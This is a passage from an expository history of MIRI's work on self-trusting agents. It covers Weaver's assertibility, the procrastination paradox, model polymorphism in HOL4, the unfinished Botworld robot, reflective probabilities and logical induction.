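The remedies so far strengthen the agent's theory. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also relaxes the condition under which an agent may act. Weaver imagines a machine M that may perform some action once it has established a sentence A. M builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. As in the notebook problem, M cannot conclude from this report that A is true. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows the check will succeed.

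Letting M act on "A is provable", just as it may act on A, deals with this case, but Weaver shows that this change to the rule does not go far enough. Suppose the condition for acting is "for every n, A(n)". M may be able to prove that each instance is provable and yet be unable to prove the general statement. One example of A(n) is "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in M's theory", which no consistent theory of this kind can prove for all n. Or M may have proved "A is true or A is provable" without proving either alternative, though either would entitle it to act.

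Weaver's answer is a new predicate, As(φ), for "φ is assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting φ. A rule he calls capture allows the step from φ to As(φ). Assertibility also passes through "and", "or" and "for every n". For instance, if each A(n) is assertible, so is "for every n, A(n)". And if φ → ψ and φ are both assertible, so is ψ. Weaver leaves out the opposite rule, from As(φ) to φ, because adopting it would mean accepting every justification as valid in advance, including any that relied on the rule itself.

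Omitting this rule keeps self-reference harmless. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L held, capture would make L assertible, contradicting L, so L is false. With the missing rule, L would be true if it were assertible, so its falsity would imply that it is not assertible. But that is L itself, which would be a contradiction. Without the rule, the argument stops once it has shown that L is false. Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain As, since assuming that L is either assertible or not would make a contradiction assertible.

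A theory S extended in this way, with a further axiom that its main axioms are assertible, proves that all its own theorems are assertible. The proof goes through a derivation line by line, using the facts that the axioms are assertible and that the rule of inference preserves assertibility. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because S proves that its theorems are assertible, not that they are true. Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that whenever A permits an action, As(A) permits it too. This settles all the cases above. For example, M can infer from "A is true or A is provable" that A is assertible, so it may act.

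Weaver proves that if S is sound, M will not act on false sentences of arithmetic, because the extended theory never proves As(A), As(As(A)) or any deeper nesting of As for a false arithmetical sentence A. This can fail when S is unsound. If S is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the extended theory is consistent but proves As(0 = 1).

All of this concerns an assistant that only thinks. Building a successor that acts is harder, because M must endorse every judgement the successor might make, rather than a single judgement reported to it. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by keeping the second agent as an assistant. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may change.

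For a successor that must act, his solution again uses unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, where each is one more than the next. Agent 1 may take an action if it can prove that doing so makes the goal assertible with κ₁ copies of As in front of it. The same rule applies to agent 2, with κ₂ copies. Agent 1 can prove that agent 2 will act, and that agent 2 will first have proved that its action makes the goal assertible with κ₂ copies. Whatever agent 2 proves is itself assertible, which adds one more copy and brings the total to κ₂ + 1 = κ₁. So agent 1 may activate agent 2, and both use the same theory.

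The theory is consistent because any finite number of these axioms holds for ordinary numbers if κ₁ is large enough. But ordinary numbers cannot satisfy all the axioms at once, because no infinite sequence of them goes down by one at every step. Weaver acknowledges that his system is nonstandard, and he thinks the same of the two infinite sequences of agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had presented. He doubts that the problem of delegated action, in its current form, has a standard solution. Agent 1 establishes the goal only with κ₁ copies of As in front of it. No rule allows the agent to remove them, so it never establishes that the goal will be achieved.

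### The button nobody presses

Too much trust leads to the opposite failure. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is that a certain button gets pressed at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it keeps its source code and faces the same choice at the next step. If the agent's theory contains its own soundness schema, the agent can reason as follows.

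1. If I do nothing now, then at the next step I will either press the button or do nothing.
2. I will do nothing at the next step only if I have proved that the button will still get pressed.
3. Whatever I prove is true.
4. So the button will get pressed either way, and I may do nothing now.

The agent does nothing. At the next step it can reason the same way, so it does nothing again, and it never presses the button.

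The paradox arises in the unmodified suggester-verifier design. Suppose the fallback is to press the button, which has a utility of 1. Doing nothing has the same utility as the agent's next action, which will be either the fallback or an action the agent has proved to be at least as good. By line 3, the next action's utility is 1 in both cases, so doing nothing now is as good as pressing the button, and the verifier accepts it.

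The reasoning does not depend on the fact that a theory containing its own soundness schema is inconsistent, and it would persuade anyone with enough confidence in their later self. Fallenstein and Soares report that it reappears in almost the same form in a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes the same regress running backwards through time. A mathematician proves a theorem by citing her advisor's proof, her advisor had cited her own advisor's, and so on through infinitely many advisors, so everyone has a proof although nobody ever did the work. This cannot happen in PA, because each advisor would have to use a weaker theory than her student, and such a sequence must end.

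Herreshoff's chain of weaker theories never ends, and the paradox returns there even though the theories are consistent. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which its axioms are true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains additional "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on).

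Putting the button into the chain shows why. Let agent n use Tₙ and press the button at step n unless Tₙ proves "some agent presses after step n". Tₙ can reason about agent n+1 as follows. If agent n+1 presses, then some agent presses after step n. If it doesn't, Tₙ₊₁ must have proved that some agent presses after step n+1, and since Tₙ₊₁ is sound, some agent does. So Tₙ proves that some agent presses after step n, and agent n does not press. This holds for every n, so nobody presses. Yet Tₙ proves that somebody will, and it also proves of each particular agent that it won't. Any model that satisfies both claims must contain an agent who presses at a step larger than every ordinary number.

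The argument requires that a computer can list the theories, so that they can refer to one another, but an artificial agent could only use theories that meet this requirement. Replacing soundness with a weaker condition might not help either. One such condition is 2-consistency, which is stronger than consistency but much weaker than soundness. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) recall that a computer cannot list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong theories in which every theory is 2-consistent and proves the 2-consistency of the next. They ask how far this result extends to sequences that no computer can list, a question that Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov had each raised.

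### Between the paradox and the obstacle

Without the soundness schema, the agent with the button has only plain ZFC and cannot get past line 3. It therefore finds no proof that doing nothing is acceptable, so it takes the default action and presses the button. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A remedy has to let the agent approve an exact copy of itself without letting it wait forever. This is difficult because waiting is the same as approving an exact copy. In both cases, the agent leaves its code unchanged and lets its later self decide.

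Distrust also has odd effects. Fallenstein and Soares make their agent closely resemble a Gödel machine by setting its fallback to "carry on unchanged", so that it has to prove a rewrite strictly better than its own future. The agent cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case its unchanged self might find a proof that approves the best possible policy. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is better than staying as it is.

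Whether trust is dangerous depends on the kind of goal. If an agent's goal is that nothing harmful ever happens, any failure occurs at a definite step, and the agent acting at that step had a proof that should have prevented it. But the goal that a button eventually gets pressed can fail without failing at any particular step. Parametric polymorphism is a somewhat blunt way to handle the button, because it makes the agent press at once even if it has a good reason to wait. If an agent at step t must prove that somebody presses the button between step t and step t+κ, pressing it now satisfies this for every κ, while waiting does not, because κ might be 0. Fallenstein later extended the method with ordinals, so that an agent could also pursue a goal such as eventually finishing a task, without having to fix a deadline immediately.

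*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes joint work with Paul Christiano on a sound version of the chain, in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. Replacing Herreshoff's soundness axioms with the single axiom "if C(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent" gives such a chain. The earlier argument still shows that the theories are consistent if ZFC is, so the new axioms are all true and the theories are sound.

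Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for an important class of claims. Suppose a successor proves "at every step, the world is intact", and a computer can check the claim for any particular step. If the claim were false, it would fail at some step. The successor's theory could then prove that failure by calculation, contradicting the theorem. So if the successor's theory is consistent, the claim is true. An agent in this chain can therefore trust its successor on any statement of the form "for every step, X holds", where each case is checkable. It cannot extend that trust to "there is a step at which the button gets pressed", so the paradox does not arise.

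Utilities are harder to fit into this form, because a comparison between two infinite futures is not obviously a claim about each step. Fallenstein and Soares manage it for discounted utility, where the weights of the steps have a finite sum. They compare an upper bound on the proposed action's utility with a lower bound on the fallback's. The upper bound is the action's utility over its first m steps plus the highest possible utility from every later step. The lower bound is the fallback's utility over its first n steps, with zero utility assumed after that. The proposed action is at least as good as the fallback exactly when the upper bound is at least the lower bound for every m and n. If the environment is computable, each of these comparisons can be checked, so the claim has the right form.

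Fallenstein and Soares thought this more promising than the finite tower because it allows an indefinite series of rewrites. Each successor's theory still proves slightly less than its parent's, though never less than PA. The drawback is the restriction on goals. Kosoy's remedy for procrastination in her oracle version is nearly the same restriction, since she would admit only utility functions for which any shortfall shows up within a finite time.

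### Agents that search in a fixed order

The suggester in these designs may propose anything. In 2015 *a simple model of the loebstacle* replaced it with agents that look for proofs in a known order, which makes it possible to see exactly when trust succeeds. The agents A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on all use PA, and each can quit, explode or continue. Aₙ gets 0 if it quits, −10 if it explodes, and 2^(−n) plus whatever the next agent gets if it continues. If every agent continues, Aₙ gets 2^(1−n) in total, so A₀ gets 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Continuing is the best policy as long as no later agent explodes.

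Each agent has a finite list of pairs of an action and a utility level. It goes through the list from the highest utility to the lowest, and for each pair it looks for a proof in PA that the action yields at least that much utility. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

Suppose the first entry on the next agent's list is "explode", with some utility above −10. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that exploding has that utility, so the next agent will pass over the entry. But if PA were inconsistent, the search would find a proof at once and the next agent would explode. Because PA cannot prove its own consistency, Aₙ cannot prove that the next agent won't explode. If it did explode, continuing would be worth at most 1 − 10 = −9. Aₙ can easily prove that quitting is worth 0, so it quits if its list contains any utility above −9 and no higher than 0, and gives up its reward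 even though the next agent would not have exploded.

Suppose instead that every agent's list begins with "continue", at some utility below 2^(1−n), and that PA can prove this about the lists. Let Z be "every agent continues". If PA proves Z, then it proves that continuing yields at least the utility in the first entry, so every agent's first search succeeds and every agent continues. PA can reproduce this argument, so it proves "if Z is provable, then Z", and by Löb's theorem it proves Z. Löb's theorem caused the earlier obstacle, but here it makes trust possible, because the agents act on the proof it guarantees. Payor's lemma, which researchers took up in 2023, yields self-fulfilling proofs of a similar kind.

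The success depends on the order of the entries. An entry for "quit" may come before the entry for "continue" if the "continue" entry guarantees no more than 2^(−n). An inconsistency in PA would then only make the next agent quit, and Aₙ would still have its own payment. But if an agent has to consider any entry for "explode" before it reaches a correct entry for "continue", trust fails, even though no agent in the line would ever explode.

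## Model polymorphism in a theorem prover, 2015 to 2017

The remedies of 2013 and 2014 existed only as pen-and-paper proofs. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) tried to implement a remedy of this kind in software that checks every step. They chose model polymorphism, in which an agent proves its successor safe across a hierarchy of models of its logic. Ramana Kumar was a Cambridge doctoral student working on theorem provers. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, few people had tried to model verification systems inside verification systems. Fallenstein thought that researchers who studied only the mathematics might misjudge where the engineering would be difficult.

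### A logic and its copy

Higher-order logic (HOL) is a formal theory with a richer language than Peano arithmetic, where "for every" ranges only over numbers. In HOL it can also range over functions, properties of numbers, properties of those properties, and so on. Every expression has a type, such as "number", "truth value" or "function from numbers to truth values", and a function can be applied only to something of the right type. Types can contain variables, a feature known as polymorphism, so a single definition of a list's length works for lists of numbers, truth values or anything else.

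HOL4 is a theorem prover for this logic. A user writes definitions and states a theorem, then guides the program towards a proof. Only the kernel, a small part of the program, can create theorems, and it does so by applying the rules of HOL. A mistake elsewhere in the program may stop the user from finding a proof, but it should not produce a false theorem.

Fallenstein and Kumar needed to reason in HOL about what HOL proves, so they worked with two copies of it. They proved their own theorems in outer HOL, using HOL4. Inner HOL is a description of the same logic within outer HOL. In outer HOL, Suc x is the number after x. Its inner counterpart is a small tree of data recording the name "Suc" applied to the name "x". Inner proofs are data too, so outer HOL can prove facts about them, much as PA can by coding sentences as numbers. Here □φ means that inner HOL proves the inner copy of φ.

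### From provable to true

The aim was to prove □φ → φ in outer HOL by reasoning about models of inner HOL. Such a model interprets each type as a non-empty set and each expression as a member of the set for its type. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, had already used HOL4 to show that every theorem of inner HOL is true in all such models. Their proof shows that each rule of inference preserves truth.

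This does not violate Gödel's theorem, because it leaves open whether inner HOL has any models. If it had none, even "0 = 1" would count as true in all of them. To conclude φ itself, one needs a model of inner HOL in which φ is true only if it is true outside.

Fallenstein and Kumar built a model that contains a faithful copy of the outer world. A function called to_inner sends each number, list or other outer object to a different member of the model, which stands for that object. Their program then works through a sentence from its smallest parts upwards. For Suc x, it proves that the inner "x" stands for the number x and the inner "Suc" stands for the operation of adding one, so the inner "Suc x" stands for the number after x. When it reaches the whole sentence, it has proved that the inner copy is true in the model exactly when the outer sentence is true. If the sentence contains terms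 the user has defined, the program repeats those definitions in inner HOL and adjusts the model to match.

In one of Fallenstein and Kumar's examples, Safe(t, v) means v ≠ t + 1. The sentence "for every t, Safe(t, 0)" is true, because no natural number plus 1 equals 0. The program produces the theorem "if inner HOL proves this sentence, then the sentence is true". It can do the same for false sentences, such as the one with 1 in place of 0. As with the wrong pairs in the two registers, the theorem for a false sentence implies that inner HOL is consistent. Ordinary HOL cannot prove that, so they had to assume something more.

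### What one step of trust costs

They assumed that a very large infinite set exists, one whose size, or cardinal, is strongly inaccessible. An uncountable cardinal is strongly inaccessible if one cannot reach it by taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or by combining smaller sets when there are fewer of them than the cardinal. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists, but set theorists often study what follows if one does.

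Fallenstein and Kumar show that an outer type µ (mu) of this size can serve as a universe of sets. Each subset of µ that is smaller than µ corresponds to a member of µ, so µ satisfies the axioms of set theory that the model requires. If µ is also larger than HOL's basic infinite type, outer HOL proves □φ → φ for every φ that does not mention µ. Kumar's earlier work had assumed a list of set-theoretic axioms written out in HOL. The assumption about µ's size is stronger than a model of HOL needs, but it is well known, so deriving the axioms from it gives readers more reason to think the list is right. Fallenstein and Kumar did not prove the converse, that those axioms imply a large cardinal.

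An agent that assumes one inaccessible cardinal can trust a successor that uses ordinary HOL. But the successor's own proofs cannot assume such a cardinal, so it cannot trust a further successor in the same way. Letting φ be the conditional "if µ is inaccessible, then ψ" fails because µ would have to contain a copy of itself, and the program ends up requiring µ to be smaller than µ. The conditional can mention a different type, ν (nu), instead. The successor can then assume that ν is inaccessible, but the parent has to assume that both ν and µ are inaccessible and that µ is larger. The descending chain therefore returns, with nested cardinals in place of T+2, T+1 and T.

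### An unspecified number of cardinals

Model polymorphism keeps the nested cardinals but leaves their number open. Fallenstein and Kumar define a sequence of assumptions about µ:

- LCA(0): µ is at least as large as HOL's basic infinite type.
- LCA(t+1): µ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset for which LCA(t) holds.

LCA(3), for instance, requires three strongly inaccessible cardinals, each smaller than the next.

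Their illustration is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If every version had to keep the same replacement mechanism, engineers could verify that mechanism once, and a single step of trust would be enough. Fallenstein and Kumar want to let a new version change the mechanism as well, including its proof checker. They read Safe(t, v) as "version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". Their reflection principle is that, for every v,

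if □(for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)), then for every t, LCA(t+1) → Safe(t, v).

The reason is that if LCA(t+1) holds for a given number t, the largest cardinal provides a model of inner HOL, and the smaller ones make LCA(t) true in that model. Whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, so Safe(t, v) is true in this one. Since the model agrees with the outer world, Safe(t, v) is true there too. The model may differ slightly for each t, which is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from. The software carries out this argument for any predicate Safe whose definition contains no type variables.

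### One replacement from start to finish

Suppose that version v₀ is running. It installs a version v only after its checker has accepted a HOL proof of the sentence

for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v).

An engineer, or v₀ itself, has written v₁, which has a faster file system and a redesigned replacement mechanism. To get v₁ installed, its author proves the following in HOL.

1. Until something replaces it, v₁ never overwrites the file. This is Safe(0, v₁), and it is a matter of ordinary software verification.
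2. v₁ installs a version w only if HOL proves "for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, w)". To show this, the author has to verify v₁'s new checker as well as the code that calls it.
3. Assume LCA(t+1), and suppose that v₁ installs some w. By step 2, HOL proves the required sentence about w, so by the reflection principle Safe(t, w) is true.
4. v₁ is therefore safe until it installs a new version, and any version it installs is safe for t updates. So LCA(t+1) implies Safe(t+1, v₁).
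5. Step 1 covers the case of no updates and step 4 covers every larger number. Together they give "for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₁)".

v₀ checks the proof and installs v₁. The author did not need to know anything about w except that v₁ would demand a proof about it, as the Vingean principle requires. The reflection principle in step 3 uses up one cardinal, but installing w also uses up one update, so the two numbers stay equal. For this reason, v₁ can demand exactly the same kind of proof from w as v₀ demanded from v₁, and the line of versions need not weaken.

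The builders can apply the same five steps to v₀ before they switch it on. If they accept LCA(3), they can rely on v₀ for three updates, v₁ for two, v₂ for one, and v₃ until it is replaced. To rely on v₀ for any number of updates, they have to accept LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that LCA(t) holds for every t in a model one can construct from ZFC plus a Mahlo cardinal, a strongly inaccessible cardinal whose size equals the number of strongly inaccessible cardinals below it. This is a much stronger assumption, though not an unusual one in set theory.

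Model polymorphism treats the unknown number t as an ordinary variable, states the assumption about it in the sentence the agent proves, and derives the step of trust as a theorem. Unlike parametric polymorphism, it needs no special constant or new axioms. An agent can therefore prove something about every t, but only on the condition LCA(t). It could remove the condition by taking "LCA(t) for every t" as an axiom, but then its successor's proofs could not also use that axiom.

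Model polymorphism shares some weaknesses with parametric polymorphism. The required sentence must hold at t = 0, where no inaccessible cardinal is available, so each version's own behaviour must be provable in ordinary HOL, just as Tκ proves nothing about ordinary mathematics beyond what PA proves. Because t, like κ, may be 0, an agent whose goal is that a button eventually gets pressed still has to press it at once.

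Other theorem provers had dealt with reflection differently. Milawa lets a user replace its proof checker, given a proof that the new checker accepts only what the old one could prove. This avoids the question of trust, but the new checker can be faster or more convenient but not stronger. Nuprl's reflection rule carries a level number, and each use of the rule may rely only on proofs that use it at lower levels, so the levels count down here too. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped that their method could lead to an extensible HOL that would accept a stronger checker given a proof that the checker's theorems are true.

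### Difficulties in the software

According to MIRI, the most important difficulty that had not been apparent from the theory came from HOL's polymorphism. A constant such as "length" has a separate instance for each type of list, and the model has to interpret these instances correctly. There are infinitely many, so the program handles only those that occur in the sentence it is processing, which are finite in number. It also labels each type's copy in the model, because if two types had the same copy, it could not reliably tell their instances apart.

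HOL also has a choice operator, which picks an unspecified object that has a given property. The inner operator has to pick the counterpart of whatever the outer one picks. To guarantee this, Fallenstein and Kumar had to extend the earlier proof that basic HOL has a model. The program had about 1,800 lines of code, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

MIRI included the paper among five particularly noteworthy results it sent to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation assessing its research. Open Philanthropy collected the assessments in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One reviewer observed that the paper formalised a proof system but apparently did not implement a checker to run within HOL. The reviewer found it hard to predict how far the methods would go in a practical application, and classed the project as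 high-risk and high-reward. In a reply available from Open Philanthropy, MIRI agreed with this overview and said that Kumar's follow-up had been "slow going" because of rough edges in HOL.

### The robot in Botworld

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies, gave the follow-up a $36,750 grant. The institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* describes a plan to implement toy agents that reason about modifying themselves. Kumar also hoped to encourage theorem prover developers to support this kind of reasoning.

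The toy agents were to run in Botworld, a grid world that MIRI had released for studying self-modification. A Botworld robot is part of the grid, where other robots can inspect, destroy or reprogram it, whereas an agent in the traditional framework stands outside its environment and only exchanges observations and actions with it. The task was to build a robot with the suggester-verifier design that would modify itself into a provably safe robot of the same design. "Safe" might mean, for example, that a particular robot survives.

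*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) reported partial progress by early 2017. Kumar and Fallenstein had formalised Botworld in HOL, with robots that run programs in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. They used a state of the grid with a hole for the robot's decision. Filling the hole with the proposed action or with the default gives the two futures that the suggester's proof has to compare. They had designed and written the suggester-verifier program and proved part of its correctness. Their library for model polymorphism and Candle, a verified theorem prover that the project needed, were both unfinished. They had not yet built a robot that could make the replacement.

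One obstacle was that the robot has to run whatever suggester it contains. The natural way to do this is to let a CakeML program execute code that it receives as data, but researchers were still working out how to specify and verify programs that do so. Kumar and Fallenstein pasted the suggester's code into the larger program instead.

Scale was a worse problem. A suggester's proof takes place in inner HOL, so it needs inner definitions of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism. The running time of the 2015 software grew faster than linearly with the number of definitions. As a partial remedy, Kumar and Fallenstein developed an alternative library that treats definitions as axioms wherever possible instead of rebuilding them.

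By then the pair had changed their goal from building the robot to finding out how far theorem-proving technology was from making that possible. Kumar thought building the robot was possible but harder than expected, and estimated that it would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 spent on the prerequisites. HOL4 had already checked the reflection principle, so most of the remaining work was engineering, though Kumar also wanted improvements to model polymorphism itself.

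The project seems to have stopped there. Kumar and Fallenstein presented it on 28 March 2017, according to the programme of AITP's *2nd Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Theorem Proving*. *Verification / Security / Containment* (Kumar, 2019) describes two results from 2018, neither of which requires a system to trust its successor: a verified box that limits an AI to answering questions, and a verified compiler running on a verified processor.

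Others continued work on the tools. The theorem prover Candle became available, and CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists the proof about HOL's models among the work that led to Candle. Amin's 2026 proposal, which also requires proofs for self-modification, cites Kumar's thesis on self-verification but not the 2015 paper on reflection. Nobody appears to have finished the Botworld robot or used model polymorphism in another agent.

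MIRI had already begun to move away from proof. It called logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, its biggest news of 2016. Kumar and Fallenstein ended their 2017 talk by calling for an improved suggester-verifier design that could support logical induction.

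## From proof to probability and logical induction, 2013 to 2016

MIRI's researchers began looking for alternatives to proof soon after they found the Löbian obstacle. An agent that cannot prove its successor's conclusions might still assign them a high probability, which is often enough to act on. To do this, the agent needs beliefs about beliefs, which can lead to the same kind of self-reference that causes trouble for proofs. Alfred Tarski had shown in 1936 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence meaning "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true.

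### Nearly exact beliefs about one's own probabilities

Paul Christiano came to a 2013 MIRI workshop with the idea that a system might be able to describe its own probabilities even though it cannot define truth. He, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proved version after version impossible before finding one that seemed to work. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

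Their system gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ). The probabilities are coherent: every theorem has probability 1, every contradiction has probability 0, and the probabilities of sentences that exclude one another add up in the usual way. The language also has a symbol for P, so some sentences are about the system's own probabilities. The reflection principle requires that, for every φ and all fractions a and b,

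if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The condition is a fact about the system, while the sentence in quotation marks is one the system assigns a probability to. If P(φ) is 0.62, the system is certain that this probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63, between 0.6199 and 0.6201, and in every other open interval around 0.62. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.62.

This small allowance avoids the liar paradox. Let G be the sentence "the system gives G a probability below 0.3".

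- If P(G) were below 0.3, the system would be certain that it was below 0.3. That is what G means, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would be certain of that too, and so certain that G was false. P(G) would then be 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.3, every open interval around it reaches to both sides, so the principle never settles whether the probability is below 0.3. The system can give probability 0.3 to its being a tiny amount below and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or a tiny amount above. P(G) is then 0.3, as it should be.

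If the principle required certainty about exact values, the third case would also fail, because the system would be certain that P(G) was exactly 0.3 and therefore that G was false. Christiano considered the restriction modest, pointing out that he never relied on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers when he wrote code.

To prove that such a system exists, the four started from any coherent assignment P and considered the collection of all coherent assignments that describe P correctly in this sense. An assignment in this collection need not describe itself correctly, so they used a fixed-point theorem to show that some P belongs to its own collection. The proof gives no way to find this P, and no program could compute it. A program that calculated P to within 0.1 would give an answer near 1 for every provable sentence and near 0 for every refutable one, but no program that answers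 for every sentence of arithmetic can separate the two.

Yudkowsky therefore did not claim that the result removed the Löbian obstacle. He said the theory still lacked a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong showed that, for any system that meets some mild conditions, Löb's theorem fails when "the system gives φ a probability of at least 0.9" replaces "the system proves φ". If this version of the theorem held, a system that could prove "if the system gives φ a probability of at least 0.9, then φ is true" could already prove φ.

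His counterexample takes φ to be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The system can prove that 0 ≠ 1, so it can also prove that it gives "0 ≠ 1" a probability above, say, 0.95. Because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation provably sum to 1, it can then prove that "0 = 1" has a probability below 0.05. This refutes the condition in "if the system gives '0 = 1' a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", so the system can prove the whole conditional. Yet it does not prove 0 = 1. The same argument fails for ordinary provability, because a consistent theory that proves 0 ≠ 1 cannot prove that it does not also prove 0 = 1.

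The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails for a system whose beliefs about its own probabilities are only nearly exact, because the step from □ψ to □□ψ loses a little precision. If the system gives ψ a probability of at least 0.96, it can be nearly certain only that this probability is at least some number slightly below 0.96. In the probabilistic version of the proof, the self-referential sentence L might be "if the system gives L at least 0.95, then φ". Because of the loss, the argument proves only "if the system gives L at least 0.96, then φ". This does not establish L, which also covers probabilities between 0.95 and 0.96. The proof fails however small one makes the loss, because it needs the loss to be zero.

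Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic systems could trust one another to within an arbitrarily small margin. His counterexample removes a reason for thinking such trust impossible, but it does not establish his conclusion, since the conditional in it is provable only because its condition is false. It does not show that a parent agent can trust its successor about actions that may well turn out to be safe, which is the trust the parent needs.

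An agent also should not believe in general that φ is true whenever it gives φ a probability of at least 0.9, since even a well-calibrated agent can be wrong up to one time in ten at that level. A more sensible counterpart to soundness is that a parent who learns that its successor will give φ a probability of at least p should also give φ at least p. This kind of trust must still avoid the procrastination paradox.

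### Sentences as priced bets

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a computable system for handling computational uncertainty, which the paper calls logical uncertainty. This is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not computed. For example, someone who knows how to calculate π may still not know its 87,653rd digit, and would need more thinking rather than new observations to find it.

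Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the digit is 7. This is a truth of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a sentence cannot be less probable than one that implies it. A perfect Bayesian reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with a market. On each day n, the reasoner publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.5. A slow deductive process also publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

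Traders buy and sell shares at the published prices. A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy on each day n, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy may depend on every price up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a very small change in a price can change an order only very slightly.

The value of a trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true, and for most sentences this is still unknown. The definition of exploitation therefore uses the holdings' value under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit.

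- The market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem appears, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on. Its possible loss never exceeded what it had spent before the theorem appeared.
- PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears, every remaining assignment makes at least one of the two true, so the holdings are worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this indefinitely without ever finding out which sentence is true.

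A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit using a strategy that a program can compute efficiently. This requirement is weaker than the older standard of rationality that no bookmaker should be able to design a set of bets that a reasoner is sure to lose. Only a logically omniscient reasoner could meet the older standard, because a bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the reasoner doesn't can design such bets.

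### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program and prove that it meets this standard. The program first needs a way to set prices against a single trader. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule for adjusting any given set of prices. The rule raises the price of each sentence the trader would buy by the number of shares it would buy, and lowers the price of each sentence it would sell by the number it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the trader's strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

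At such prices, the trader buys a sentence only if it costs $1 and sells one only if its price is zero, so it cannot profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n under any assignment of truth values. Its total gain over all days is therefore less than $1.

The algorithm must do this for every efficient trader at once. It can enumerate them by listing programs together with time limits. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that might exceed it. It then combines the traders into one, weighting trader k with a budget of b dollars by 1/2^(k+b), and sets its prices against this combined trader.

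If any one trader could exploit the market, so could the combination, because that trader's profits would grow without limit even after the weighting, while the others together could lose at most $2. But the combination never gains as much as $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The continuity requirement also deals with the liar paradox. If a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5" at every price below 0.5 and sell it at every other price, no price would balance the market. But a continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the prices approach 0.5 so closely that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 0.5 they will fall on. With 0.3 in place of 0.5, they approach 0.3, which is also the probability that the 2013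 system gives G. Continuity works much as the open intervals did, letting traders respond to prices with any finite precision but never to an exact value.

### Beliefs that run ahead of proof

A logical inductor learns patterns among theorems before the deductive process reaches them. A system that believed theorems only once they were proved would be of little use to an agent judging a successor. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, whose proofs may be enormously long. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability the inductor assigns to φₙ on day n, approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof of φₙ appears only long after day n.

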